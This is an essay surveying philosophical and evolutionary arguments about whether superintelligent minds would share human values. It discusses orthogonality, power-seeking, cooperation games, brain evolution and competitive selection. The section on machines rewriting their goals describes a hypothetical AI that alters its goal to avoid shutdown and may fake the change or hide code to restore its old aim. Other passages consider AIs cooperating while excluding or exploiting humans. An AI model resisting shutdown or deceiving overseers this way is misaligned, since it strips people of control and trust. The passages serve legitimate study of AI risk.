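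Yudkowsky argues that a successful mind need not feel boredom, even if boredom evolved because it is useful. Only a certain amount of exploration is useful. Someone who moves to a new city and wants good dinners should try many restaurants at first, but eventually she should settle on the best one. People are unusual in wanting novelty for its own sake. Most minds that maximise something would explore only while it helped, then repeat the best option they had found.

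Yudkowsky would be happy with a future that didn't look human, such as a galaxy of strange beings who pursued pleasures he couldn't understand. But he thinks such a galaxy would come about only if someone's values favoured it, and the paperclip maker's values don't favour it.

Yudkowsky's examples are persuasive about a single mind that controls everything and pushes one set of values to the limit, but less so about a civilisation of many minds, where one that lacked boredom would leave the others free to try new things. He leaves most of the supporting argument to his earlier essays. Still, a mind that cared deeply about everyone's welfare but had no notion of boredom might give each person the same perfect afternoon for ever, which shows why concern for others might not be enough for a good future.

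### Whether the paperclip maker would become ethical

Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that a machine built to make paperclips might reason its way to ethics. He begins with the difficulty of specifying what a paperclip is. Programmers would have to decide whether to count staples, clips 20 nanometres long, which are too small to hold paper, and clips so flimsy they would snap on first use. They would also have to decide whether usable clips count if the machine has already turned all the paper into more clips. They couldn't answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to work out its own final goal.

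At first, it seems impossible for a mind to learn its final goal. A mind whose final goal is to make paperclips can learn that it should dig for ore by checking whether digging leads to more paperclips. But to learn the final goal itself, it would have to check that goal against some further standard, which would then be its real final goal. Petersen calls this Hume's dilemma.

Petersen replies that people manage it all the time. When Dickens's Scrooge comes to prefer warmth and company to money, one could say that he always wanted happiness and has found a better way to get it, but "happiness" is too vague to guide anyone's actions. Petersen thinks people look for coherence, adjusting their beliefs and desires until they fit together and treating none of them as beyond question. A machine with a complex goal would have to do the same.

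Coherence must also hold over time. The philosopher Sharon Street describes Hortense, who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays and schedules surgery for a Tuesday to save on anaesthetic. Hortense knows she will be horrified on Tuesday and cancel, so she has to plot against her future self, perhaps by hiring thugs to carry her to the hospital. An agent that wants its plans to succeed needs to cooperate with its future selves.

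Software has no sharp boundary between a future self and someone else. A program can split in two, copy itself or exchange memories, so the planner and whoever carries out the plan may be linked only by a shared goal. Petersen uses Bostrom's term "teleological thread" for a series of agents linked this way. A machine that expects successors to continue its goal should realise that it is itself a successor of the people who designed it, and that their purposes help determine its goal. The designers wanted paperclips to hold paper together, so filling the solar system with clips and leaving nobody to use them would not serve their purpose.

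Even if the designer was a villain who wanted revenge on an office supply shop, she got her goals from a long line of other people, and the machine finds no sharp boundary at which to stop tracing them back. It ends up looking for the most coherent combination of everyone's goals, which, in Petersen's view, is what ethical reasoning is.

The step from successors to predecessors is the weakest part of the argument. The machine has a reason to make its successors share its goal, because they will then make paperclips, but it has no similar reason to adopt the purposes of its predecessors. Many people who know that sexual desire evolved because it led to children still use contraception, without feeling that they have misunderstood what they want.

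Coherence doesn't guarantee kindness either. Petersen mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection that a Caligula who aimed to maximise suffering could be thoroughly coherent. He also concedes that engineers might specify a paperclip down to its alloy and dimensions, leaving the machine nothing to work out. He puts the chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical at about 30 per cent.

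Language models make part of Petersen's case more plausible. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up its research. GPT-4o answered that it would not, because its aim would be to save lives and end suffering. The model filled in an underspecified goal with human purposes, much as Petersen hoped. But a model's answers in a conversation are weak evidence of how an agent with real power would act.

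### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

Other critics of the orthogonality thesis argue from a superintelligence's abilities. The philosophers Müller and Cannon argue that since humans can ask whether their goals are sensible, a superintelligence should be able to as well, and should see that a planet is worth more than the paperclips it could be turned into. Peter Railton suggests that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other, citing the cognitive deficits of psychopaths.

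In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung accepts that a superintelligence might be better than anyone at moral reasoning, and might even write the best papers in ethics. He denies that it would therefore care about its conclusions. A mind that wants only paperclips has a motive to reconsider its goal only if reconsidering would lead to more paperclips, which would very rarely be the case.

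However, people do change their final goals. Bostrom mentions someone who doesn't particularly like children but decides to have one, expecting to value the child for its own sake. Dung suggests that our final goals may be basic drives such as eating and breathing, which nobody revises. This is doubtful, since hunger strikers have starved themselves to death for a cause. He argues more convincingly that AI systems may differ from us, because their training fixes their goals by a process separate from their reasoning.

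Dung also examines an argument from Olle Häggström that would close the gap between knowing what is right and wanting to do it. It has three premises:

1. There are objective moral truths, a view known as moral realism.
2. These truths are knowable, so a superintelligence would know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it, a view known as moral internalism.

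It seems to follow that a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally. Many experts hold at least one of the views involved. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards realism. About 41 per cent favoured internalism and 45 per cent favoured its opposite, externalism. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so fairly few may accept both realism and internalism.

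Many internalists also hold only the weaker view that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational. A machine might be neither. But Dung argues that even the strong version offers no protection. A professor of ethics might correctly teach that cruelty is wrong and be completely unmoved by the fact. Strong internalists usually allow that such a person could exist, but they say she isn't making genuine moral judgements, perhaps because she uses the word "wrong" without meaning it. They would have to say the same of a superintelligence that declared that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips. Their theory is about which statements count as moral judgements, and it doesn't limit what the machine can do.

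Bostrom anticipated the objection that this machine lacks moral knowledge and so isn't superintelligent. He replied that a mind might lack some faculty that full moral understanding requires and still be able to predict, plan and exert enormous power. Even genuine moral motivation might be too weak to change behavior, as it is for the many people who believe they should give more to charity but don't.

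Philosophers still dispute realism and internalism, but experiments could help answer another open question, whether a mind can learn certain abilities without having certain final goals. Dung holds that refuting the orthogonality thesis would mean showing that it can't. Most advanced AI systems are trained with reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward, and engineers can choose nearly any reward. Some programs trained on video games have learned to pursue a pointless goal skilfully, collecting points by going round in circles indefinitely.

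Dung allows that this may not generalise. Perhaps a mind can master a wide range of difficult real-world tasks only if its training rewards the right things, and those rewards might also shape its goals. Heylighen expects single-minded machines to get stuck in a small niche, and Railton suspects that amoral ones would have other intellectual weaknesses.

### From possible minds to likely ones

A mind can be possible without being likely. Bostrom notes that the orthogonality thesis doesn't imply that every combination of goal and intelligence would be easy to build. A superintelligence devoted to human welfare is as possible as one devoted to paperclips. To predict which minds will exist, he suggests looking at their designers' goals and competence or, if someone copies a human brain into software, at the values of the person copied.

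The same caution applies to Omohundro's drives. *AI prediction case study 5* finds strong evidence in his paper that an AI could develop them, but says it takes further assumptions to show that most AIs would. Thorstad argues that an agent won't necessarily seize power just because power would help it reach its goals. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. The paperclip maker has no such values, so his argument barely changes the prediction of what it would do. But the argument does give a reason to doubt that engineers will build anything so single-minded.

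In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asks how well one can predict an agent's choices without knowing its goals. He models this ignorance by drawing the goals at random, so that each outcome is equally likely to be the agent's favourite. Suppose one door leads to a choice among three outcomes and another leads only to a fourth. The agent's favourite has a 75 per cent chance of being behind the first door, so the agent will probably choose the door that keeps more options open. If each door leads to two outcomes, one cannot predict the agent's choice without knowing its goals.

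Tarsney proves that no convergent goal, including power, can rank every pair of options in this way. He finds that predictions improve when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which would let it bring about almost any outcome. However, the probabilities also depend on how people train real AI systems, since their goals aren't drawn at random.

Most of these arguments consider one mind at a time. Bostrom's picture of unlimited expansion assumes a singleton, and he warns that rivals would complicate the reasoning in ways that nobody fully understands. A latecomer might find that others had already claimed every star. An agent whose partners could inspect its goals might miss good bargains unless it made keeping its promises a final goal. Dung cites work by Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström on other exceptional situations in which an agent has reason to change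 its final goals. A mind that wanted only paperclips might therefore fail because other minds refused to deal with it, or it might outgrow them by taking resources that they left alone out of consideration for others.

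## The view that competition produces caring minds

Minds that compete for the same resources can often do better by working together. Some researchers therefore expect competition to produce minds that care about one another, even if nobody designs them to. Evolution is harshly competitive, yet it produced friendship and parental love. If something similar happened among AI systems, a good future would depend less on whether engineers gave the first superintelligence the right goal. But the ability to reward or punish one another gives partners reasons to cooperate that don't extend to anyone much weaker, so the outcome would depend heavily on who takes part.

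### From competition to affection

The AI researcher Beren Millidge made the case for this view at a workshop in San Diego in December 2025. *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (Millidge, 2026) contrasts two futures. In "AI monotheism", one AI gains all the power, so everything depends on its goal. In "AI polytheism", perhaps trillions of AIs compete in some kind of balance. Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" predicts that such competition would eliminate every value except the drive to survive and multiply.

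Millidge replies that humans are a product of such competition. Plankton have lived with it for far longer, in an ocean where conditions are much the same everywhere, and no single species has replaced the rest. An organism that spends energy on one ability has less for others. When a species becomes very common, its rivals also benefit more from specialising in countering it, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection. Millidge doubts that plankton value anything, so they are evidence only that competition preserves variety.

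Millidge explains kindness by looking at social animals. Affection wins an animal friends who will help when it is in trouble. Play and curiosity lead it to explore. Anger makes it punish cheats, and even envy is useful, because it turns a group against any member who is becoming too powerful to restrain. Millidge says anyone with a pet can see that other animals have such drives too. Human cultures then built ideas such as duty and justice on these drives, and each generation taught the ideas to the next. He regards liberalism as a similar invention, since it lets people who disagree about religion or politics work together. He expects societies of AIs to arrive at similar rules independently, much as birds and bats both evolved wings.

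Affection evolved because it was useful, but someone who comforts a friend usually does so because she wants her friend to feel better, not because she has calculated the benefit. Selection turned a useful behaviour into a final goal, and the argument holds only if something similar happens among machines.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists use a game called the prisoner's dilemma to study when cooperation is worthwhile. In one version, two traders exchange sealed crates. Each can cooperate by sending a full crate or defect by sending an empty one. The table shows what the first trader gains.

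| | Second trader sends a full crate | Second trader sends an empty crate |
|---|---|---|
| **First trader sends a full crate** | 3 | 0 |
| **First trader sends an empty crate** | 5 | 1 |

If they will never meet again, the first trader does better by sending an empty crate whatever the other does, since 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. The second trader can reason the same way, so they each end up with 1 when they could each have had 3.

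Now suppose that after each exchange there is a chance δ of another. The second trader sends full crates until he receives an empty one, and then sends only empty crates for ever. If the first trader always cooperates, she can expect to gain

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

If she cheats at once, she gains 5 and then 1 in every later round:

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to

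δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

If the chance of another exchange is 90 per cent, honesty is worth 30 and cheating 14, but if the chance is 20 per cent, honesty is worth 3.75 and cheating 5.25.

Punishing for ever is risky, because a single crate lost in a storm could end the trade. A trader who plays tit-for-tat opens by cooperating and then copies the other's last move. (The transcript of Millidge's talk has the opening move the wrong way round.) A more forgiving version sometimes overlooks an empty crate. Millidge calls this version the optimal strategy, but no strategy is best against every partner. The best strategy against someone who always sends full crates, for example, is to cheat every time. Repeated dealings make cooperation possible but don't guarantee it, because if each trader expects only empty crates from the other, neither has a reason to send a full one.

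The calculation also assumes that the victim can retaliate. Suppose the second trader is so weak that he must keep sending full crates even when cheated. Cheating brings in 5 every round and honesty 3. If the chance of another round is 99 per cent, cheating is worth 500 in total and honesty 300, so a long relationship makes exploitation more attractive. If the victim can retaliate a little, let p be what the cheat still gains in each later round. Honesty is then at least as good as cheating only when the chance of another round, δ, is at least 2/(5 − p). If p is 2, that chance must be at least two-thirds, and if p is 3 or more, cheating is always better. A superintelligence that could take what it wanted from humans, and lose little when they resisted, would have no reason of this kind to treat them well.

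### Conditions for cooperation

Millidge's first condition for values like ours to evolve is therefore rough equality of power. He doesn't require exact equality, because an AI that controlled a fifth of the world's computers might be stronger than any other and still lose if the rest united against it. A singleton faces no such check, and Millidge agrees that its values would depend on what its makers put into it.

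The agents must also have something to gain from one another. People want many different things at different times, so they can usually find a trade. A mind that wants only paperclips and a mind that wants only staples have less to offer each other, particularly if both need the same steel. The agents also need to remember who cheated and tell others, or a cheat could move on to a new victim. They need to communicate well enough to plan together.

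Millidge adds that cheating must be possible but preventable. Much of morality exists to discourage lying and betrayal, and he thinks some of it would disappear if nobody could deceive anyone.

His last condition is limited computing power. He regards a rule such as "thou shalt not steal" as a rough summary of the experience that thieves usually suffer because other people punish them. People follow the rule because working out the consequences of each possible theft would take too long. A mind that could do the calculation every time wouldn't need the rule. It might still cooperate for centuries, but it would always be looking for the best moment to betray its partners, even if that moment never came. This condition is hard to reconcile with any hope that greater intelligence brings greater care, since the most intelligent minds would be the least likely to meet it.

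### Helpless infants and large brains

Theories based on retaliation don't easily explain why parents care for infants. A newborn can't return a favour or punish neglect, yet human parents look after it for years. Kinship explains this better than reciprocity does. Parents who neglected their infants left fewer descendants, so selection favoured parents who cared for their young. Some researchers think this care also helped make humans intelligent.

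*Extraordinary intelligence and the care of infants* (Piantadosi and Kidd, 2016) proposes a feedback loop. A large head does not pass easily through the birth canal, so a species with large brains has to give birth early, while the head is still small. Its newborns are helpless, and only intelligent parents can keep them alive. Intelligent parents need large brains, so their children have to be born even earlier.

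Piantadosi and Kidd built a simulation in which each individual has a head size, an age at birth and a level of intelligence. An infant's chance of surviving birth drops as its head grows past a radius of 5.48 centimetres, a typical size for a human newborn. An infant that survives birth then reaches adulthood with probability

P = e^(−γM/I)

where M is the time it takes to mature, I is its parent's intelligence, and γ sets how dangerous childhood is. Doubling the parent's intelligence halves the rate at which children die. If half the children of one parent reach adulthood, about 71 per cent of those of a parent twice as intelligent will do so.

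Piantadosi and Kidd ran the simulation with populations of 1,000 for 100 generations. Populations that started with late births tended towards smaller brains and even later births. Those that started with early enough births and large enough brains tended towards larger brains and even earlier births, although nothing in the model rewarded intelligence except the care of infants. Piantadosi and Kidd present this as proof that the loop is possible, and they ask readers to treat the theory as tentative. The results depend on the numbers they chose, and something else must have brought human ancestors to the point where the loop could start.

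They then tested the link in 23 genera of living primates, excluding humans. They compared the age of weaning, a measure of how helpless the infants are, with adults' scores on tests of cognition. The correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.62, which means that in roughly four out of five pairs of genera, the one that weaned its young later was also the more intelligent. The link remained when they allowed for how closely the genera are related. It also held up well in 18 further analyses, each controlling for a different measure of brain or body size, though in two of them it fell just short of statistical significance.

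Late weaning may reflect slow growth as much as helplessness. *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* (Hawkes, 2023) draws on work by Barbara Finlay and colleagues, who found that the size of a mammal's brain depends on how long it takes to develop. Slow development could then produce both late weaning and large brains, without infant care selecting for clever parents.

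Care may also matter because it keeps young animals fed while they learn. *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* (2023) points out that a growing brain uses a lot of energy but works poorly until it has matured and practised. Young animals with such brains are worse than adults at finding food, so others have to feed them. On this account, parents needn't be especially intelligent, but an animal can't sustain a brain that takes years to become useful unless its parents provide generously. Crows and parrots fit both explanations because they are unusually intelligent and their young depend on their parents for a long time.

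### Shared child-rearing

Human mothers rarely raise children alone. The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy argues that help from fathers, grandmothers and others shaped how humans relate to one another. Young chimpanzees start eating solid food while still nursing and can feed themselves by the time they are weaned. Hawkes describes how human ancestors moved into places that lacked foods small children could handle, so the children depended on others for longer. Hrdy hypothesizes that these infants' struggle to survive produced the strong human desire for emotional connection.

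*Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution* (2025) describes the problem from the infant's side. Helpers aren't always nearby, and some are less willing than others. Even mothers adjust their care to the help they expect, in both humans and marmosets, small South American monkeys that raise infants together. An infant that could read faces and hold an adult's attention would have done better than one that couldn't.

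This explains why infants are good at winning care, but it explains less about why anyone gives it, since a baby who charms his aunt is serving his own interests. The primatologists Judith Burkart and Carel van Schaik argue that raising young together favours a readiness to help others, and that human ancestors combined this readiness with the intelligence of apes. Marmosets are useful to both supporters and critics of the theory, because they share infant care far more than chimpanzees do but show no sign of being more intelligent. If Burkart and van Schaik are right that humans needed both the readiness to help and the intelligence of apes, shared care alone doesn't produce intelligence.

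### Diet and solitary intelligence

Diet is a rival explanation for the large brains of primates. For about 20 years, the leading theory was the social brain hypothesis, that primates evolved large brains to manage complicated relationships. DeCasien and colleagues (2017), in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*, tested it on more than 140 species, over three times as many as earlier studies. After they controlled for body size and for how closely the species are related, diet predicted brain size, but group size, social system and mating system didn't. Fruit-eaters had about 25 per cent more brain tissue than leaf-eaters, according to KPBS (2017), a public broadcaster.

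Leaves are everywhere, but fruit ripens in scattered places at different times and often has a tough skin. A fruit-eater therefore has more to remember and work out, and its richer food also helps fuel a larger brain. In *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, DeCasien explains that she began the project after noticing a contradiction in earlier work. One study had found the largest brains in monogamous species, and another had found them in species whose groups contain several males and several females. Researchers had presented both findings as support for the social brain hypothesis.

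Later studies have given the hypothesis more support. *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022) reached the conclusion stated in its title. *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates* (Shultz and Dunbar, 2022), a review of 44 published analyses, found that the result depends on how brain size is measured. Social and cooperative behaviour was associated with the absolute size of the brain and of the neocortex, its outer layer, while diet was associated with brain size relative to the body. Robin Dunbar is a leading proponent of the social brain hypothesis, but *Why big brains?* (2021), a comparison of primates and carnivores, also found some support for it in primates, though the evidence for diet was stronger.

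None of this directly tests Piantadosi and Kidd's theory. DeCasien and colleagues measured how primates live together, and the size of a species' groups doesn't determine how early it weans its young. Their result does weaken the broader claim that getting along with others made primates clever.

Some intelligent animals have little social life. Bears and most members of the weasel family live largely alone but have relatively large brains, as Swanson, Holekamp and colleagues (2012) note in *Multiple Determinants of Whole and Regional Brain Volume among Terrestrial Carnivorans*. Mother bears still look after their cubs, so octopuses are a better test of whether intelligence needs parental care. Octopuses can open jars and learn their way through mazes. Their mothers guard the eggs but typically die around the time the eggs hatch, so the young have to manage alone from their first day. Parental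 care is evidently not necessary for this kind of intelligence, although octopuses live only a few years and don't build on what earlier generations learned.

Even if care was essential to the evolution of human intelligence, machine intelligence might develop without it. Engineers can copy a trained AI system in full, so the copy never goes through a helpless infancy.

### Cooperation among AIs

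AIs may have other reasons to cooperate, and Millidge thinks they could become much better at it than humans. They could send one another their internal states directly, without putting them into words. They could remember a betrayal from 60 years ago, read one another's code for signs of deceit, and expect to deal with the same partners for a very long time. In the traders' game, δ would then be close to 1 and cheating would be very hard to hide.

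Distrust also limits the size of human organisations. A pharaoh who sent a general to conquer a province had to worry that the general would come back and take the throne. An AI could reduce this risk by sending a copy of itself. Millidge suggests that separate minds might merge into "super-minds", much as single cells once joined to form animals. These super-minds would need defences against members that began multiplying for their own benefit, as cancer cells do. Over interstellar distances, even copies might come to value different things.

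He doubts that a super-mind of this kind would care only about paperclips, because other minds wouldn't join unless its values offered them something. A commenter in the online discussion *When does competition lead to recognisable values* replied that a small offer could be enough. A mind that wants staples and has 1 per cent of the bargaining power could join a paperclip maker to form a mind that cares 99 per cent about paperclips and 1 per cent about staples. Both might gain, and the future would still consist of paperclips and staples.

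These advantages mostly help AIs cooperate with one another. Humans can't transmit their thoughts or let others inspect their minds, so they would be slow to work with and hard to verify. Perfect monitoring would also make good character less necessary, because a mind that knows others can read its plans will keep its promises whether or not it cares about anyone.

### Machines that rewrite their goals

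An AI could respond to the same pressure by acquiring concern that is more than strategic. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a paperclip maker that has reached human-level intelligence and expects its programmers to switch it off. It considers promising to respect their welfare, but they would realise that it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was safe from them. So it changes its final goal, giving half the weight to paperclips and half to what the programmers want.

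The change makes sense even if the machine judges it by its old goal. Suppose the machine has a 10 per cent chance of escaping shutdown if it keeps that goal and a 90 per cent chance if it changes, but will then devote only half its resources to paperclips. It can expect 45 per cent of the greatest possible output if it changes and 10 per cent if it refuses. In the story, the machine later extends its concern to the rest of humanity, because people it didn't care about would have reason to fear it, so it no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips by the time it is powerful enough to do so.

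This works only if the machine cares how others will treat it and they can see at least part of its goal. An AI far more powerful than everyone else has no reason to change its goal. Miller and colleagues therefore reject only a strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that nearly any goal can go with nearly any level of intelligence in every environment. They accept the weaker claim that each combination is possible in some environment.

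The machine would gain even more by only pretending to change, so others would look for evidence that is hard to fake. The machine might provide it by making its code easier to read. It might also hide a program that would later restore its old goal, and then sincerely change. The reformed machine would have good reason to search itself for such a program, because it would not want to become a paperclip maker again.

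Wanting to influence others doesn't always lead to honesty or kindness. A machine dividing $100 with someone might give itself a horror of accepting less than $80, so that the other side gives in. Miller and colleagues also imagine a machine defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker who knows the castle is weak will destroy it, one who knows it is strong will leave it alone, and one who is unsure will only raid the fields. If everyone knows that the machine can't lie, its silence reveals weakness, because it would have announced strength. If the machine loses 100 when the castle is destroyed and 10 when the fields are raided, an honest machine loses 50 on average, while one with a reputation for lying loses 10.

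Under extreme competition, the paperclips almost disappear from the machine's goal. If AIs meet in random pairs every day and need allies to survive, everyone will prefer an AI that devotes 51 per cent of its concern to treating its allies well over one that devotes 50 per cent. Each AI therefore has to give up slightly more of what it originally wanted than its rivals do, until almost none of it is left. The survivors would be loyal allies, but a machine that started out caring about human welfare would lose that concern, just as another would lose its interest in paperclips. The AIs could avoid this by agreeing to limit how much of their concern goes to allies, though each would fear that the others were secretly breaking the agreement.

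### Useful cooperation and real concern

Readers of Millidge's talk objected that he conflates useful cooperation with friendship. One commenter contrasts caring about a friend for her own sake with treating her well because it is useful. People who cooperate because it is useful may do so out of habit, without calculating the benefit each time, and this can look like loyalty from the outside. But such habits are easy to drop. The commenter had used one kind of appointment calendar for five years and switched soon after someone suggested a better one. An AI that was kind out of habit could abandon its partners just as quickly once betrayal became more useful. The commenter adds that a sufficiently strategic AI could explore without curiosity and punish cheats without anger, so competition might reward these behaviours without producing the feelings.

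Natural selection produced the feeling in humans, but it may have had few alternatives. Early humans couldn't calculate the value of each friendship over a lifetime, and lasting affection worked well enough. Selection among AIs could produce the same feeling only if they were similarly limited, or if they could prove their trustworthiness by changing their goals, as Miller and colleagues describe. Another commenter doubts that the details would match even then, since evolution could have given tool-using social animals instincts as different from ours as a crab's leg is from a mouse's.

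The cooperating AIs might also leave humans out. One reader wrote that a society of machines could have trust and reputation without extending either to people, and without any of the machines being conscious. Companies already make agreements and protect their reputations, but he doesn't care about companies for their own sake, and a world containing only companies would seem dead to him. Another reader compared humans facing cooperating AIs to a wild animal that strays into a town, where the people act together in dealing with it even if they disagree about everything else.

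When a commenter wrote that no natural force, including competition, reliably produces goodness, Millidge mostly agreed. He claimed only that competition can produce goodness, that it did so in human evolution, and that the result depends on the circumstances. He still thinks that many different starting points may lead to cooperation, but he accepts that this cooperation might not include humans or reflect values we consider good. A further reply questioned even the human example, on the grounds that people learned to be good to others of similar power and that their treatment of other species is less encouraging.

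Millidge advises that, in a world of many AIs, we give as many of them as possible values that overlap with ours. They would then have strong reasons to unite against a paperclip maximizer. He also hopes that brain-computer interfaces will let people take part in the AIs' society as fuller partners, though one commenter expects humans to be dead before that could help. If the advice works, the AIs' concern for people will come mainly from those who trained them, and competition will only need to leave it intact.

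## The view that competition removes care

Competition could also wear away concern for others, whether that concern came from evolution or from engineers. Looking after others takes time and resources, and a rival that puts them into growth instead will grow slightly faster. Several researchers have concluded that, if nobody restrains this process, very capable minds that care about little except making more of themselves will dominate the far future.

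### Why past progress is no guarantee

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) argues that the history of life on Earth may mislead us about where evolution leads. Life began with single cells and now includes beings that write music and look after strangers. Bostrom uses the name "Panglossian", after the optimist Pangloss in Voltaire's *Candide*, for the view that evolution tends to produce better things and will go on doing so. Even if only one living planet in a million ever produced intelligent beings, those beings would look back on a history of steady advance and would not see the other planets. A real trend can also end when conditions change. Love and play helped our ancestors to leave descendants, but they may not help minds that can copy themselves within hours.

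Bostrom worries that competition could eliminate the activities that make life worth living, such as humour, art, dancing, friendship, sport and raising children. These all take time or resources. If their benefits no longer make up for that, minds that give them up will outcompete the rest. He imagines a future in which the most successful minds do dull, repetitive work without a break to improve the eighth decimal place of some economic measure.

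Some of these activities might survive because they advertise a mind's abilities. A peacock's tail shows that its owner is healthy, because a sick bird couldn't grow one, and making people laugh may similarly show that someone has a quick mind. But a mind that could prove its abilities by opening its code to an inspector wouldn't need humor for this purpose.

Constant work need not be miserable. In *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, an excerpt from his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) considers emulations, which are copies of human brains running on computers. He warns readers against asking how they would feel if they had to work constantly and never saw their families again, since the emulated workers might be very different from them. Competition could favour workers who love their jobs, but only if happy workers produced more, so their happiness would depend on that advantage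 lasting.

### A rich civilisation with nobody in it

In Bostrom's other scenario, competition removes experience altogether. Companies today often hire an outside accountant who does the books better and more cheaply than their own staff. Emulations could likewise outsource parts of their minds. One might replace its own arithmetic with a bought module, then its memory for faces, then its way of making plans. Each replacement saves money, and an emulation that refuses them falls behind.

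If consciousness depends on how the parts of a human mind work together, competition could eliminate it. The economy would keep growing and might build things more intricate than anything today, but nobody would be there to enjoy them. Most people would see no worth in this kind of survival and progress.

The scenario depends on an unfeeling module being able to do the same work as a feeling mind with fewer resources. If consciousness makes some useful ability possible, or lets a mind achieve it with fewer resources, competition will preserve consciousness at least for that ability. Bostrom doesn't claim to know which is true, only that the process includes no test of whether anyone is still conscious.

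### What a tenth of the surplus costs

Suppose one lineage of minds reinvests everything it produces and grows by 10 per cent in each period, which might be a year or a century. Another lineage spends a tenth of that surplus on its members' welfare, so it grows by 9 per cent. After 1,000 periods the first has outgrown the second by a factor of

(1.10/1.09)^1000 ≈ 9,250

| Periods | Growth of the first lineage relative to the second | Second lineage's share if it began with half of everything | Second lineage's share if it began with 99 per cent |
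|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 times | 29% | 98% |
| 500 | 96 times | 1% | 51% |
| 1,000 | 9,250 times | 0.01% | 1% |

A head start only delays the result. But the second lineage has still grown about 10^37-fold, and someone who wanted as many good lives as possible might be delighted with it.

That figure also shows that unlimited room is an unrealistic assumption. A lineage that began with a tonne of equipment would need the mass of more than 10 billion suns. Both lineages would run out of material long before then. If the larger one respected the smaller one's property, their shares would then stop changing, but otherwise the smaller one could lose everything.

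The example also assumes that each lineage passes on its values perfectly. Selection removes a trait only if it works faster than heirs change their values. If 1 per cent of each lineage's wealth went to heirs with the other lineage's values in every period, the share held by those who spend on welfare would settle at about 39 per cent, even though their wealth would still grow more slowly.

Coordination would also change the result. If the two lineages agreed to each spend a tenth on welfare, neither would gain on the other.

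The second lineage could also match the first by reinvesting everything for 1,000 periods before it began to spend. This works for goals that can be delayed that long, such as filling a distant galaxy with happy people, but not for feeding a hungry child. Carl Shulman made this case in 2012 on his blog Reflective Disequilibrium, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith has since analysed how far it holds.

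Finally, the arithmetic assumes that spending on welfare brings no return. If well-treated workers were productive enough to raise the return from 10 per cent to about 11.1 per cent, the second lineage could spend a tenth of it on welfare and still keep pace with the first. Much of the disagreement with Millidge is over whether care raises returns enough to cover what is spent on it. He expects it to do so among minds that need one another, while Bostrom asks what will happen to the kinds of care that don't.

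### The race to the frontier

In *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson works out what competition would do to colonists in space. The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman had argued that aggressive civilisations destroy themselves with their own weapons, so only peaceful ones live long enough to settle much of the galaxy. Hanson thought such arguments relied too much on intuition, and asked which colonists would end up in front.

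His colonists travel as "seeds" between "oases" such as stars. A seed lands, builds a colony from local resources and launches more seeds, most of which may be lost to dust or internal faults on the way. Whoever lands first keeps the oasis, because it is hard to see how anyone could enforce a claim to a star that nobody has reached.

Suppose a colony waits until it can launch 1,000 seeds, and one seed in 500 survives the journey. It will have two successors on average. A rival that leaves sooner with 500 seeds will have only one, but one is enough to continue the line, and the rival is now ahead. As long as colonies at the front have more than one successor each, some of their descendants can trade the surplus for speed. The front settles down only when no faster strategy can replace its own losses. In Hanson's notation, colonists there maximise

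x/T, subject to G ≥ 1

where x is the distance covered in each generation, T is the time a generation takes, and G is the average number of successors. Colonies grow enormously and nearly all of what they launch is destroyed. Armour is therefore extremely valuable. If one plain seed in a trillion survives a journey, making the seeds twice as hard to destroy raises that to one in a million, and doubling their hardness again raises it to one in a thousand.

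Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Colonists who fall behind still have their ancestors' preferences, so they hurry after the front instead of staying to build lasting civilisations. He suggests such a wave might already have passed Earth, which would explain why we see so much unused matter and starlight. In that case, astronomers should eventually be able to see a wall of colonising activity in the distance.

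Hanson's model needs many generations of colonists so that selection has time to work. *Space races*, a report from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, notes that his colonists make short hops, whereas probes sent directly over very long distances would go through few generations. The computer engineer Wei Dai asked Hanson whether the pressure would apply only at the borders between regions, leaving their interiors relatively untouched. Hanson (1998) replied in *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* that he doubted the interiors would stay that way for long, but that someone would have to work out a model.

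Hanson also acknowledges that he barely considers slower waves of colonists with different values, who could use what the first wave left behind. These later colonists could matter more than the racers, because most of the colonised universe would eventually lie far behind the front. He adds that his model holds technology fixed, so it shows what might spread furthest but not whether the winners would ever learn anything new.

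### Minds that value only descendants

Hanson later extended the argument from colonists to minds in general. In *On Evolved Values*, a 2021 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he observes that evolution favours whatever leads to more descendants in the long run, but that it gave humans a muddle of habits and desires instead of that single aim. A person may want children, status and sugar without knowing how these wants fit together. In a varied and changing world, a mind that knew it wanted more descendants could work out what to do in each new situation. Hanson therefore predicts that, after enough further evolution, our descendants, both artificial and biological, will directly value having more descendants.

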